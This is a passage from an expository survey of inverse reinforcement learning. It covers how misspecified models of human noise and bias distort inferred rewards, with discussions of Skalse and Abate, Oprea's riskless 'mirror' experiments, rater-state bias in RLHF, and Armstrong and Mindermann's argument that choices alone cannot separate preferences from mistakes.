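| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The two shorter horizons give almost exactly the information one would get from sorting the four weights into two pairs, or into a group of three and a single one, so the behaviour narrowed down the weight without fully revealing it. The last two columns come from a different algorithm, which Chan and colleagues started at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, so these results probably make the method look better than it is. They also show that a poor estimate of the reward can still lead to fairly good driving.

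In all these tests, the learner knew the type and strength of the bias. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model of the human to benefit from irrationality. They suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task for a robot, but they did not try this with real people.

### Which errors a noise model tolerates

In the first example, the noise model failed because the bias was strong enough to make people choose the worse option more often. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, in general, this condition determines whether the noise model fails. They assume unlimited data and ask which departures from the learner's human model make the inferred reward wrong. They judge the inferred reward by two standards. The looser standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true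 reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order.

| Human model | Errors tolerated under the looser standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability only |
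| Perfect choice | None | None |

In the maximum causal entropy model, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The model that assumes perfect choice is the most fragile, because it treats every action the person takes as one of the best.

The present-biased driver with b = 0.8 still covers the glass on most nights, so a Boltzmann-rational learner will correctly infer that covering it is better, but the driver with b = 0.7 usually leaves it bare, so the learner will infer that leaving it bare is better. Even in the first case, the correct conclusion is guaranteed only in the town where the learner observed the driver, because the penalties it inferred may still be wrong.

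None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or a wrong belief about the transitions, even under the looser standard. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, since researchers often choose γ fairly arbitrarily. However, both standards are all-or-nothing, and Skalse and Abate suppose that a slightly wrong γ would lead to a similar reward function.

### Whether small errors stay small

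No human model will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a worst case, in which a person matches the learner's model almost perfectly but is irrationally drawn to the exact actions that happen to be in the data. If actions are continuous, like steering angles, those actions are a tiny part of the range, so the person and the model can be arbitrarily close. But the learner sees only those actions, and its squared error in inferring the reward can exceed half the largest possible value.

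Nobody is likely to have a bias so perfectly matched to a dataset. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule it out, and proved that under them:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c describes how sharply behaviour depends on the reward.

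The main condition, *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where going up is best if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that the data single out one reward function, which is often untrue.

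For a wrong discount factor, they prove a limit on D:

D ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the limit is 400. A model that picked one of the four actions at random would have a D of at most 1.39. The formula therefore shows that the error shrinks as the discount factors get closer, but it gives almost no information about how large the error would be in a realistic problem.

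Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping in a gridworld, discounted future rewards too heavily, misjudged the thrusters in Lunar Lander or were still learning to play. In each case, when the person's policy was close to the model's, the error in the inferred reward was small.

They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and used behavioural cloning to train a policy on their pooled play. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before reaching landing pads that were off to one side. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the cloned policy's behaviour. It modelled the human as acting like the clone with some probability and like a near-expert otherwise. The inferred position became more accurate as that probability rose.

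This is weaker evidence about real people than it may appear, because the demonstrator was the clone, not the players. The error had to shrink eventually, since the learner's model became identical to the clone at one end of the scale. The unknown reward was also a single number. The experiment does show that the error fell steadily, without sudden jumps.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. They argue that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of whether they agree. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what the person wants, whereas rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close but express opposite preferences. They therefore use a distance that ignores scale, which is 0 if two reward functions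 rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in reverse.

They prove that, by this measure, no continuous human model is safe against small errors in the observed policy, including the Boltzmann-rational one. Suppose one person values A above B by 0.01 and another values B above A by 0.01. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the first chooses A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the observed policy is therefore enough to mistake one person for the other, even though their preferences are opposite.

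Mistakes like this may not matter much when people are almost indifferent, because they lose little if they get the wrong option. But choice rates near 50% can also come from someone with strong preferences and a very low β, for whom the mistake would be serious.

Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the discount factor γ, the inferred reward can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, where a distance of 1 is a complete reversal. For example, someone with γ = 0.95 per year is indifferent to borrowing $950 now and repaying $1,000 in a year, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes γ = 0.94 calculates that the loan is worth 950 − 940 = $10 to them. Since they refuse the loan as often as they accept it, the learner has to infer that they have a dislike of borrowing worth $10. If the loan is a hundred times larger, the inferred dislike is worth $1,000,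 although the error in γ is the same.

Adding γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, for any function Φ of the state, does not change the choices of someone with discount factor γ. This is called *potential shaping*. It adds γ × Φ(s′) when the person enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when they leave it one step later, and these cancel after discounting by γ. With the wrong γ, they no longer cancel. Because a reward function can contain shaping of any size, the remainder can outweigh everything else the person wants. The proof for wrong beliefs about transitions is similar.

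The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards, and therefore of any hidden loan, and they assume that behaviour determines the reward. Skalse and Abate look for the worst reward function among all possible ones and don't estimate how often such cases occur. They note that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one remains. Doing so may be difficult, because many ordinary decisions, such as whether to join a gym or save for retirement, balance a large immediate cost against a large later benefit.

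### Fitting the rationality parameter

A learner that must use a noise model can at least estimate the amount of noise. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this with a calibration task in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They tell a person which rewards to aim for, record what the person does, and find the value of β that makes this behaviour most probable. The learner then uses this β to infer unknown rewards.

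They tested this on grids with coloured squares, using 1,000 candidate reward functions. The learner fitted β using four known reward functions, then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown one. When simulated people made many random errors, the fitted β gave much better results than the common default of β = 1 and did about as well as the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the learner's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × shortfall) under the true reward, where the shortfall is how much less reward the choice earns than the best option. If the shortfall is 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 but only 0.00005 at β = 10, so a single mistake can lead a learner that assumes a high β to nearly rule out the true reward.

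They also argue that underestimating β is harmless if the person never errs, because the true reward remains the best explanation whatever β the learner assumes. This claim is too strong as stated. If someone always picks A, a reward difference of 2 between A and B explains their choices better under a Boltzmann-rational model than a difference of 1, even if 1 is correct. But the learner still ranks the two options correctly.

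The proof that a Boltzmann-rational learner tolerates any error in β does not contradict this, because the two cases involve different amounts of data. Suppose someone who values A above B by 1 has a true β of 0.1, so they choose A 52% of the time. In five choices, they will pick B more often than A with probability 0.45. If they do, a learner that compares the same two possibilities as before and assumes β = 10 will put the odds that B is better at 22,000 to 1 or more. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 will put the probability that B is better at only 52% after a three-to-two split in B's favour. With unlimited data, both learners will correctly favour A.

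Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested the effect of the amount of data. Their method estimates a probability distribution over rewards. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal on a grid, and trained the learner with every combination of true and assumed β. They repeated this 30 times each with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much the learner's probability of taking the best action differed from the demonstrator's.

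With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more demonstrations, using the correct value mattered more, though a slight underestimate still seemed better than a slight overestimate. The simulated demonstrators were all Boltzmann-rational, so these results are about misjudging the amount of noise, not mistaking a bias for noise.

Ghosal and colleagues tested biased demonstrators. Each was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but acted on values that a bias had distorted. Fitting β helped when the bias was heavy discounting or a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not when it was optimism or pessimism. In many cases, a learner given the exact bias did far better than one with a fitted β.

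Heavy discounting may suit this approach because it makes choices between distant rewards look nearly random, which a low β can describe. The best β for heavy discounters was about the same across reward functions, but for optimists it varied, so a value calibrated on one task was less reliable on another.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the learner could choose the type of feedback, because it could then collect more of the reliable kind. Some newer methods, described in a later section, set β separately for each comparison.

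Calibration works only if people can pursue rewards assigned to them and make the same kinds of error when pursuing their own. A close fit also doesn't prove that the learner has found the right reward. With the heaviest discounting that Ghosal and colleagues examined (γ = 0.1), a Boltzmann-rational model matched the behaviour closely, and the fitted β was nearly the same for every reward function. But almost all the candidate rewards fit the behaviour equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one.

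## Telling systematic error from random error

A fitted β measures how much error there is in someone's choices, but not whether that error is systematic or random. A driver who leaves the windscreen uncovered on two nights out of seven may be forgetting at random, or may forget every weekend. Distinguishing the two takes repeated observations of the same situation, a known right answer, or both.

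### Repeated judgements

Suppose a driver guesses on five evenings how many minutes it will take to scrape the windscreen. The guesses are 5, 7, 6, 8 and 4, and the job always takes 10. The average guess is 6, so the bias is −4, and the guesses vary around their own average with a variance of 2. Together these make up the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance = 16 + 2 = 18

Averaging the five guesses removes the variance but leaves the 16 due to bias. An observer can calculate the variance from the guesses alone, but needs to know how long the job actually takes to calculate the bias.

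In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variance further when several people judge several cases. Suppose Omar and Lena guess how long it takes to scrape a car and a van, and the true times are 10 and 20 minutes. Omar's guesses average 7 minutes for the car and 13 for the van, while Lena's average 5 and 19.

| Part of the error | In this example | Contribution |
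|---|---|---|
| Bias | The overall average error is −4 | 16 |
| Level noise | Omar's average error is −5 and Lena's is −3 | 1 |
| Stable pattern noise | Omar does better on the car and Lena on the van | 4 |
| Occasion noise | Each person's guesses vary from evening to evening | 2 |

Only the last of these is noise in the sense used here. Omar's guesses for vans are 7 minutes too low on average, and a program working for him should treat that as a bias, even if a researcher studying a thousand drivers would call part of it noise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the words in the same way, counting any persistent error in an individual judge as bias.

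Averaging over people can remove their individual biases, but only if those biases are independent. If the correlation between any two judges' individual biases is ρ, then averaging k judges reduces bias as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent ones. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve judges with similar training and a ρ of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces occasion noise to 0.29 of one judge's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, so the panel is almost as biased as a single judge.

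Random error can also arise either in a person's decision or in the action that follows. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) separates the internal decision from the action that an experimenter sees. In one of its models, the person always decides on the option that seems best but sometimes presses the wrong button. These slips are equally likely whatever is at stake, so a winter driver who only slips would take the wrong action as often on frozen mornings as in the evening, whereas a Boltzmann-rational driver errs less in the morning. An observer can tell the two kinds of noise apart by comparing the error rates, but again only if the observer knows which action is right.

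### Errors that persist

The Boltzmann-rational model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, though route B is shorter. The model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy and keep to it. The probability of a policy π is:

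P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy π earns on average. Policies with higher J(π) start out more probable, and Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the policies that best explain what the person does. The modeller must also choose how consistent to assume people are before taking reward into account. Laidlaw and Dragan set this with a parameter α. When α is low, most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state.

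The table shows this applied to the driver in the evening with β = 1. Each policy's score is its average value on a single night.

| Human model | Chance of bare glass at first | After one bare night | After four bare nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Policy distribution, α = 1 | 42% | 61% | 81% |
| Policy distribution, α = 0.2 | 33% | 79% | 95% |

Larger tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. Its inputs are the state and a string of random numbers, and each string gives a different policy. Training pushes the network to produce policies that are varied and earn a high reward. Variety is hard to measure directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the generated policies from ones drawn without regard to reward, and the first network is penalised when the second can do this easily.

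To make predictions, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 of these policies, simulated an episode with each, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from everything before it. This requires the reward function but no human data.

They tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, a Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a behavioural clone trained on other people's games, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

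Part of this advantage arose because players stood still in most time steps, so a model that captured this pattern scored well. A version of the method with no information about reward did about as well as the clone until Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those steps, and then it did badly. The Boltzmann-rational model improved after the exclusion but still did worse than the policy distribution and the clone.

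Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners for the game and paired them with a clone of human players. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model. Letting them remember the player's earlier actions made little difference, so their advantage may not have come from adapting to individual habits. They suggest that partners with memory may just be harder to train.

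The reward was known in all of these tests. If the reward is unknown, an observer can't tell whether someone who always takes route A is making a mistake or prefers the view. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this to future work.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a smaller change, letting β vary from state to state. This could describe a driver who is careful in the morning and careless at night. But as long as β is positive, the better action is still more probable in every state, so the model can't describe someone who usually gets a particular choice wrong.

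### Several demonstrators

With recordings of several people, a learner can look for what they have in common. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduce a method called IRLEED that describes each demonstrator i by two quantities. The *accuracy* term ε_i is the difference between the reward the person pursues and the true reward r, and the *precision* β_i is a separate rationality parameter for each person:

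P_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i × Q_i(s, a)), where Q_i is the action value under the reward r + ε_i

The learner adjusts the shared reward r, every ε_i and every β_i to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. More precise demonstrators have more influence on its updates to r.

Behaviour depends on the sum r + ε_i, so many combinations of r and ε_i fit equally well. The learner could even set r to zero and attribute everything to individual deviations. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large deviations in the version that uses neural networks. They acknowledge that the method may still not recover the true reward.

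A penalty like this pulls r towards the average of what people seem to pursue. Suppose three drivers act as if scraping cost 7, 10 and 13. The learner settles on about 10, which is right if their errors cancel out. If the true cost is 10 but the drivers act as if it were 6, 7 and 8, the learner settles on about 7. IRLEED can therefore remove biases that differ between people, but a bias that everyone shares ends up in the learned reward.

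In the main simulation, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the deviations at random around zero, which is the favourable case. Each dataset came from five simulated demonstrators on a small grid. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than those from standard IRL, averaged over 121 combinations of accuracy and precision. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate.

Another test used recordings of two Atari games played by a trained program and by skilled humans. The table compares IRLEED's average scores with those of inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the algorithm it extends.

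| Training data | Space Invaders, IQ | Space Invaders, IRLEED | Qbert, IQ | Qbert, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 754 | 768 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| People only | 179 | 123 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Both | 755 | 910 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

With both sources, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ on average across the two games. It also did better than it had with the program's recordings alone, so the human data helped. This is only indirect evidence about human bias, because the human recordings came from screenshots with different colours and timing from the simulated game, and the individual terms may have been correcting for those differences rather than for the players' errors.

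### How much of the error is predictable

If a deviation is systematic, someone with enough data can predict it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this to measure how much of the predictable part of behaviour a theory captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

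A lookup table achieves the lowest possible error. For each situation, it predicts the average response that other people gave, so it needs many responses to every situation. Fudenberg and colleagues had 8,906 answers from 179 Zurich students, who each stated, for each of 50 gambles, the guaranteed amount they considered equally good. The naive rule predicts that people value a gamble at its average payout.

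| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory reduces the error by 35%, and no rule with the same inputs could reduce it by more than 37%. If the average payout is the right answer, 38.23 of the naive rule's error is squared bias, which arises because the group's average answer differs from that payout. The other 65.58 is variance around the group's average.

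Some of that variation comes from lasting differences between people rather than noise from one occasion to the next. These differences count as unpredictable because the lookup table's only inputs are the two prizes and their probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their other answers or by their response times, which would make some of the apparent noise predictable.

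Completeness also depends on which situations researchers choose. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on a set where one action had a clear advantage against a random opponent. When people tried to write down random sequences of coin flips, the best model of their errors was only 24% complete. Much of their behaviour was systematic in a way that no existing theory described.

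A flexible theory may score well because it can fit almost anything. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested this on the gambles over gains from the same Zurich data by using parameter values from earlier studies instead of fitting them. On average, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility kept 85% of its much lower completeness, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. Most of prospect theory's success on these gambles therefore doesn't depend on fitting it to the people whose choices it predicts.

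### When noise looks like a bias

Averaging removes noise only if errors are equally likely in either direction, which they aren't in lopsided lists like the ones used to measure loss aversion. Economists often measure risk aversion with a similar list of choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one that gets more attractive with each row. The more often someone picks the safer gamble, the more risk-averse they seem.

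Suppose a careful person picks the safer gamble in 3 rows out of 10. Someone with the same attitude to risk who makes the opposite choice by mistake in 10% of rows will pick it 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4 times on average, and will therefore look more risk-averse. If the menu makes the risky gamble attractive in fewer rows, so that the careful person picks the safer one 7 times, the careless person will pick it 6.6 times on average and look less risk-averse.

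In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed that this can produce a false finding. Several studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of Danish adults two menus, lopsided in opposite directions. People who scored lower on a cognitive ability test looked more risk-averse on one menu and less risk-averse on the other.

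Andersson and colleagues fitted a model in which noise could vary with cognitive ability. In this model, cognitive ability was no longer related to risk aversion, but lower ability was associated with noisier choices. They recommend balancing the menus and letting noise differ between people. Letting noise differ also matters for reward learning, because a learner that assumes the same β for everyone may attribute careless people's extra errors to their preferences.

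Even a correctly specified amount of noise can make attitudes to risk hard to read. In 2018 the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed that in common softmax models, a more risk-averse person may choose the safe option less often. Consider a choice between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $30 or nothing. A standard utility function for x, measured in tens of dollars, is:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a × x)) / a

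A higher a means more risk aversion, and a = 0 means the limit where utility equals x. Someone who makes no errors takes the sure $10 whenever a is above 0.48. The table includes Boltzmann noise with β = 5.

| Risk aversion a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the sure $10 | 8% | 51% | 69% | 71% | 62% | 56% |

As risk aversion a rises, the utility curve flattens and differences in utility shrink, until noise mostly determines the choice. A learner that sees someone take the sure $10 on 62% of occasions can't tell whether a is 0.72 or 5. Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by making a itself random. The person draws a slightly different a on each occasion and takes the better option for that value, so a general increase in risk aversion always makes the safe choice more common.

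### Prospect theory without risk

It is hard to tell from gambles alone whether people who behave as prospect theory predicts are making mistakes, because a person may sincerely dislike risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, therefore compared gambles with riskless copies of them, which have a known right answer.

Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the gamble, they would get the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a *mirror*, they would get the average of all the boxes, $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever they think of risk.

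The 184 participants in the main experiment valued a set of gambles and their mirrors. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the same with chances of losing. This is the *fourfold pattern*, one of the main pieces of evidence for prospect theory. It was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong with mirrors as with gambles. Participants chose between nothing and a set of boxes, half containing a $10 loss and half a gain. When the gain is $14, the mirror pays the average of the boxes, a certain $2, yet many people wanted a larger gain before they would accept. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from the average payout with gambles, with a correlation of 0.68.

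Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a systematic mistake by people who avoid the effort of working out a complicated value. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 to make the sums easier hardly changed the results.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Banki and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity to confusion. In their analysis, it came mainly from the 75% of participants who made errors on questions testing their understanding of the instructions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly but still valued gambles as prospect theory predicts.

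According to a revised version of the comment, noisy answers alone can produce the whole pattern. Suppose 30% of people pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random, for an average of $12.50, and everyone else answers correctly. The average answer then falls to $19.50 for the mirror worth $22.50 and rises to $5.50 for the one worth $2.50. Random answers to questions about losses have the same effect. People who answer at random in one task probably do so in the other too, which creates a correlation between the two tasks.

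Another criticism, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 lower than 10 such boxes. It finds that the errors with mirrors come mainly from these participants choosing at random, and that everyone else's valuations were much closer to correct.

In *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, Oprea answers that even without the people who failed the checks, errors still lean strongly in the direction prospect theory predicts, and that the critics' use of medians hides this. Oprea had written in an earlier reply that the original paper does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

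Excluding people who fail the checks doesn't resolve the question, since they may be the ones who find the task complex. Oprea's account also predicts that people who understand mirrors well will value them correctly. It less easily explains why these people still follow prospect theory when valuing gambles, unless risk makes a problem harder to think about. In Oprea's own data, among university students with five times the usual incentives, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion only 54% as strong. So there is probably a real attitude to risk in addition to the mistakes, but a learner that fits prospect theory to hurried or confused people will overstate that attitude.

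### Discounting without delay

The same question arises about impatience. In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea asked people to value immediate payments that had shrunk by a fixed proportion several times. The task requires the same arithmetic as exponential discounting but involves no waiting. People's errors resembled hyperbolic discounting, and the size of a person's errors helped predict their choices about delayed payments.

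Noise could contribute to apparent present bias. Suppose everyone discounts exponentially by 2% a month, but 30% of answers about delayed payments are random amounts between $0 and $100. The average value given for $100 in one month is then 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 50 = $83.60, a drop of 16% in the first month. Between the twelfth and thirteenth months, the average falls by only 1.6%. An economist who didn't account for the random answers would estimate a present-bias factor b of about 0.85, although nobody is present-biased.

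This is less likely to explain the present bias in experiments on real work, where choosing tasks for the same day is about as complicated as choosing them for a later day.

### Raters under strain

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually treat disagreement between raters as noise that averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if a rater's condition affects the ratings. By a rater's *state* they mean things like mood and attention at the time, which may change after hours of distressing material. If s is the rater's state, the reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data:

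P(A preferred to B) = average over s of P(A preferred to B | s)

A rater's state has little effect on this average if it pushes different ratings in opposite directions. But suppose rested raters prefer answer A 60% of the time, and strained raters prefer it only 30% of the time. If strained raters provide half the labels, raters prefer A in only 45% of comparisons overall, and the reward model learns to prefer B. This reversal happens whenever strained raters provide more than a third of the labels, however many labels there are.

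One rater's bad afternoon causes occasion noise, but when the same working conditions affect many raters at once, their errors become correlated and no longer cancel. By the formula for panels of judges, 1,000 labels whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 are as informative as 91 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem, because raters under the same strain may agree on a wrong answer.

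Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have not yet shown that it happens, but they offer five predictions and a plan for auditing publicly available models. Most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns people who label harmful content, and much less concerns people who compare answers. Datasets often record when a rater made a choice, but rarely the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

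A developer could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift. If most raters' choices move in the same direction, the change is systematic, and if they move in different directions, it is mostly noise. The developer would still have to decide whether the rested or the tired judgement is closer to what people want.

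## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Any program that observes only choices faces the same problem as the developer comparing rested and tired raters, and more data does not solve it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this by assuming a learner with complete information about how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation. That information is enough to predict every action, but not to determine how much of the behaviour comes from what the person wants and how much comes from the planner, the process that turns those wants into actions.

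### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however strange. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a person if together they produce the person's actual policy. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that returns the person's actual policy whatever reward it receives.

Suppose a driver leaves the windscreen bare every night. The first three rows of the table are *degenerate* pairs, which anyone can build from the policy without learning anything about the driver. The last row pairs the driver from the first section, who thinks frost comes on only 3 nights in 10, with the true values of the two actions.

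| Planner | Value of leaving bare | Value of covering | What an assistant pursuing these values does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | 1 | 0 | Leaves it bare |
| Reversed: takes the worst action | −1 | 0 | Covers it |
| Indifferent: leaves it bare whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Has no reason to do either |
| Underestimates the chance of frost | −4 | −3 | Covers it |

All four explanations predict a bare windscreen every night, so watching for longer can't help us choose between them, even though most people would find the last one the most sensible.

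Allowing for random errors doesn't separate a bias from a preference either. In a single choice, a Boltzmann-rational person with parameter β and reward R has the same choice probabilities as someone with −β and −R. Researchers exclude the second case by requiring β to be positive, which already assumes that people tend to choose what they want.

Some ambiguity in IRL, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless. Other ambiguity disappears if the learner can watch a rational person in enough different environments. Ambiguity about the planner can remain even then, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward matches the person's behaviour in every environment.

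An assistant that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of harm. Its *regret* is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that knows nothing about the reward can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin to choose between the actions, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

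### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Occam's razor would identify the true planner and reward if they were the simplest pair, by this measure, that fits the observed choices.

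Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Suppose the shortest program for a driver's whole policy is 1,000 bits long. Any compatible pair can be turned into a program for that policy by adding a short instruction, say 20 bits, to run the planner on the reward. A compatible pair must therefore be at least 980 bits long, since a shorter one would give a program for the policy of under 1,000 bits. A degenerate pair can be built from the 1,000-bit policy and another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". Its length is about 1,020 bits, within 40 bits of the shortest possible pair.

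This is true even if the driver's brain does run a planner on a reward. The shortest program for the policy might contain both the planner and the reward, but a degenerate pair can put that entire program inside its own planner or its own reward. Favouring simple explanations may therefore help a learner find structure in behaviour without showing which part of it is the preference.

Simplicity also can't distinguish the true pair of reward and planner from its exact reverse. A program that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest, and a list of penalties is about as long as a list of rewards. So a driver who wants clear glass and plans fairly well takes about as much code to describe as one who wants ice and plans terribly.

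Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full description of someone's biases requires a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of that difference for each person. This part of the argument is informal, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because no pair can be much shorter than the degenerate ones.

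A more serious weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as a single 0 and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like reversing a sign, have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Small differences in length can matter too, because the usual method halves the probability for each extra bit, so 40 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a trillion. Choosing a language because it favours the right answer would build the chooser's own view of what people want into the language.

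Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that run slowly still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but a pair that combines two of them, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest, could still meet the requirement.

### Whether the argument matters in practice

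The result resembles the *no free lunch* theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, who showed in 1997 that no optimisation algorithm beats another on average across all possible problems. Engineers rarely worry about this, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. One could similarly argue that real people are not reversed planners, and that a learner restricted to plausible planners will do well.

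This reply is partly right. The proof allows every conceivable planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can work well on many well-specified problems. For example, Evans and colleagues made sensible inferences about donuts and vegetarian food by considering only a few types of planner.

An engineer will usually notice when an algorithm is badly suited to its problem, because it does badly on new data. But a learner that has settled on the wrong compatible pair of planner and reward function still predicts new behaviour perfectly, so the same test can't expose the mistake. The reason for excluding a planner must come from something other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons *normative assumptions* and compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be.

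People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to separate preferences from mistakes.

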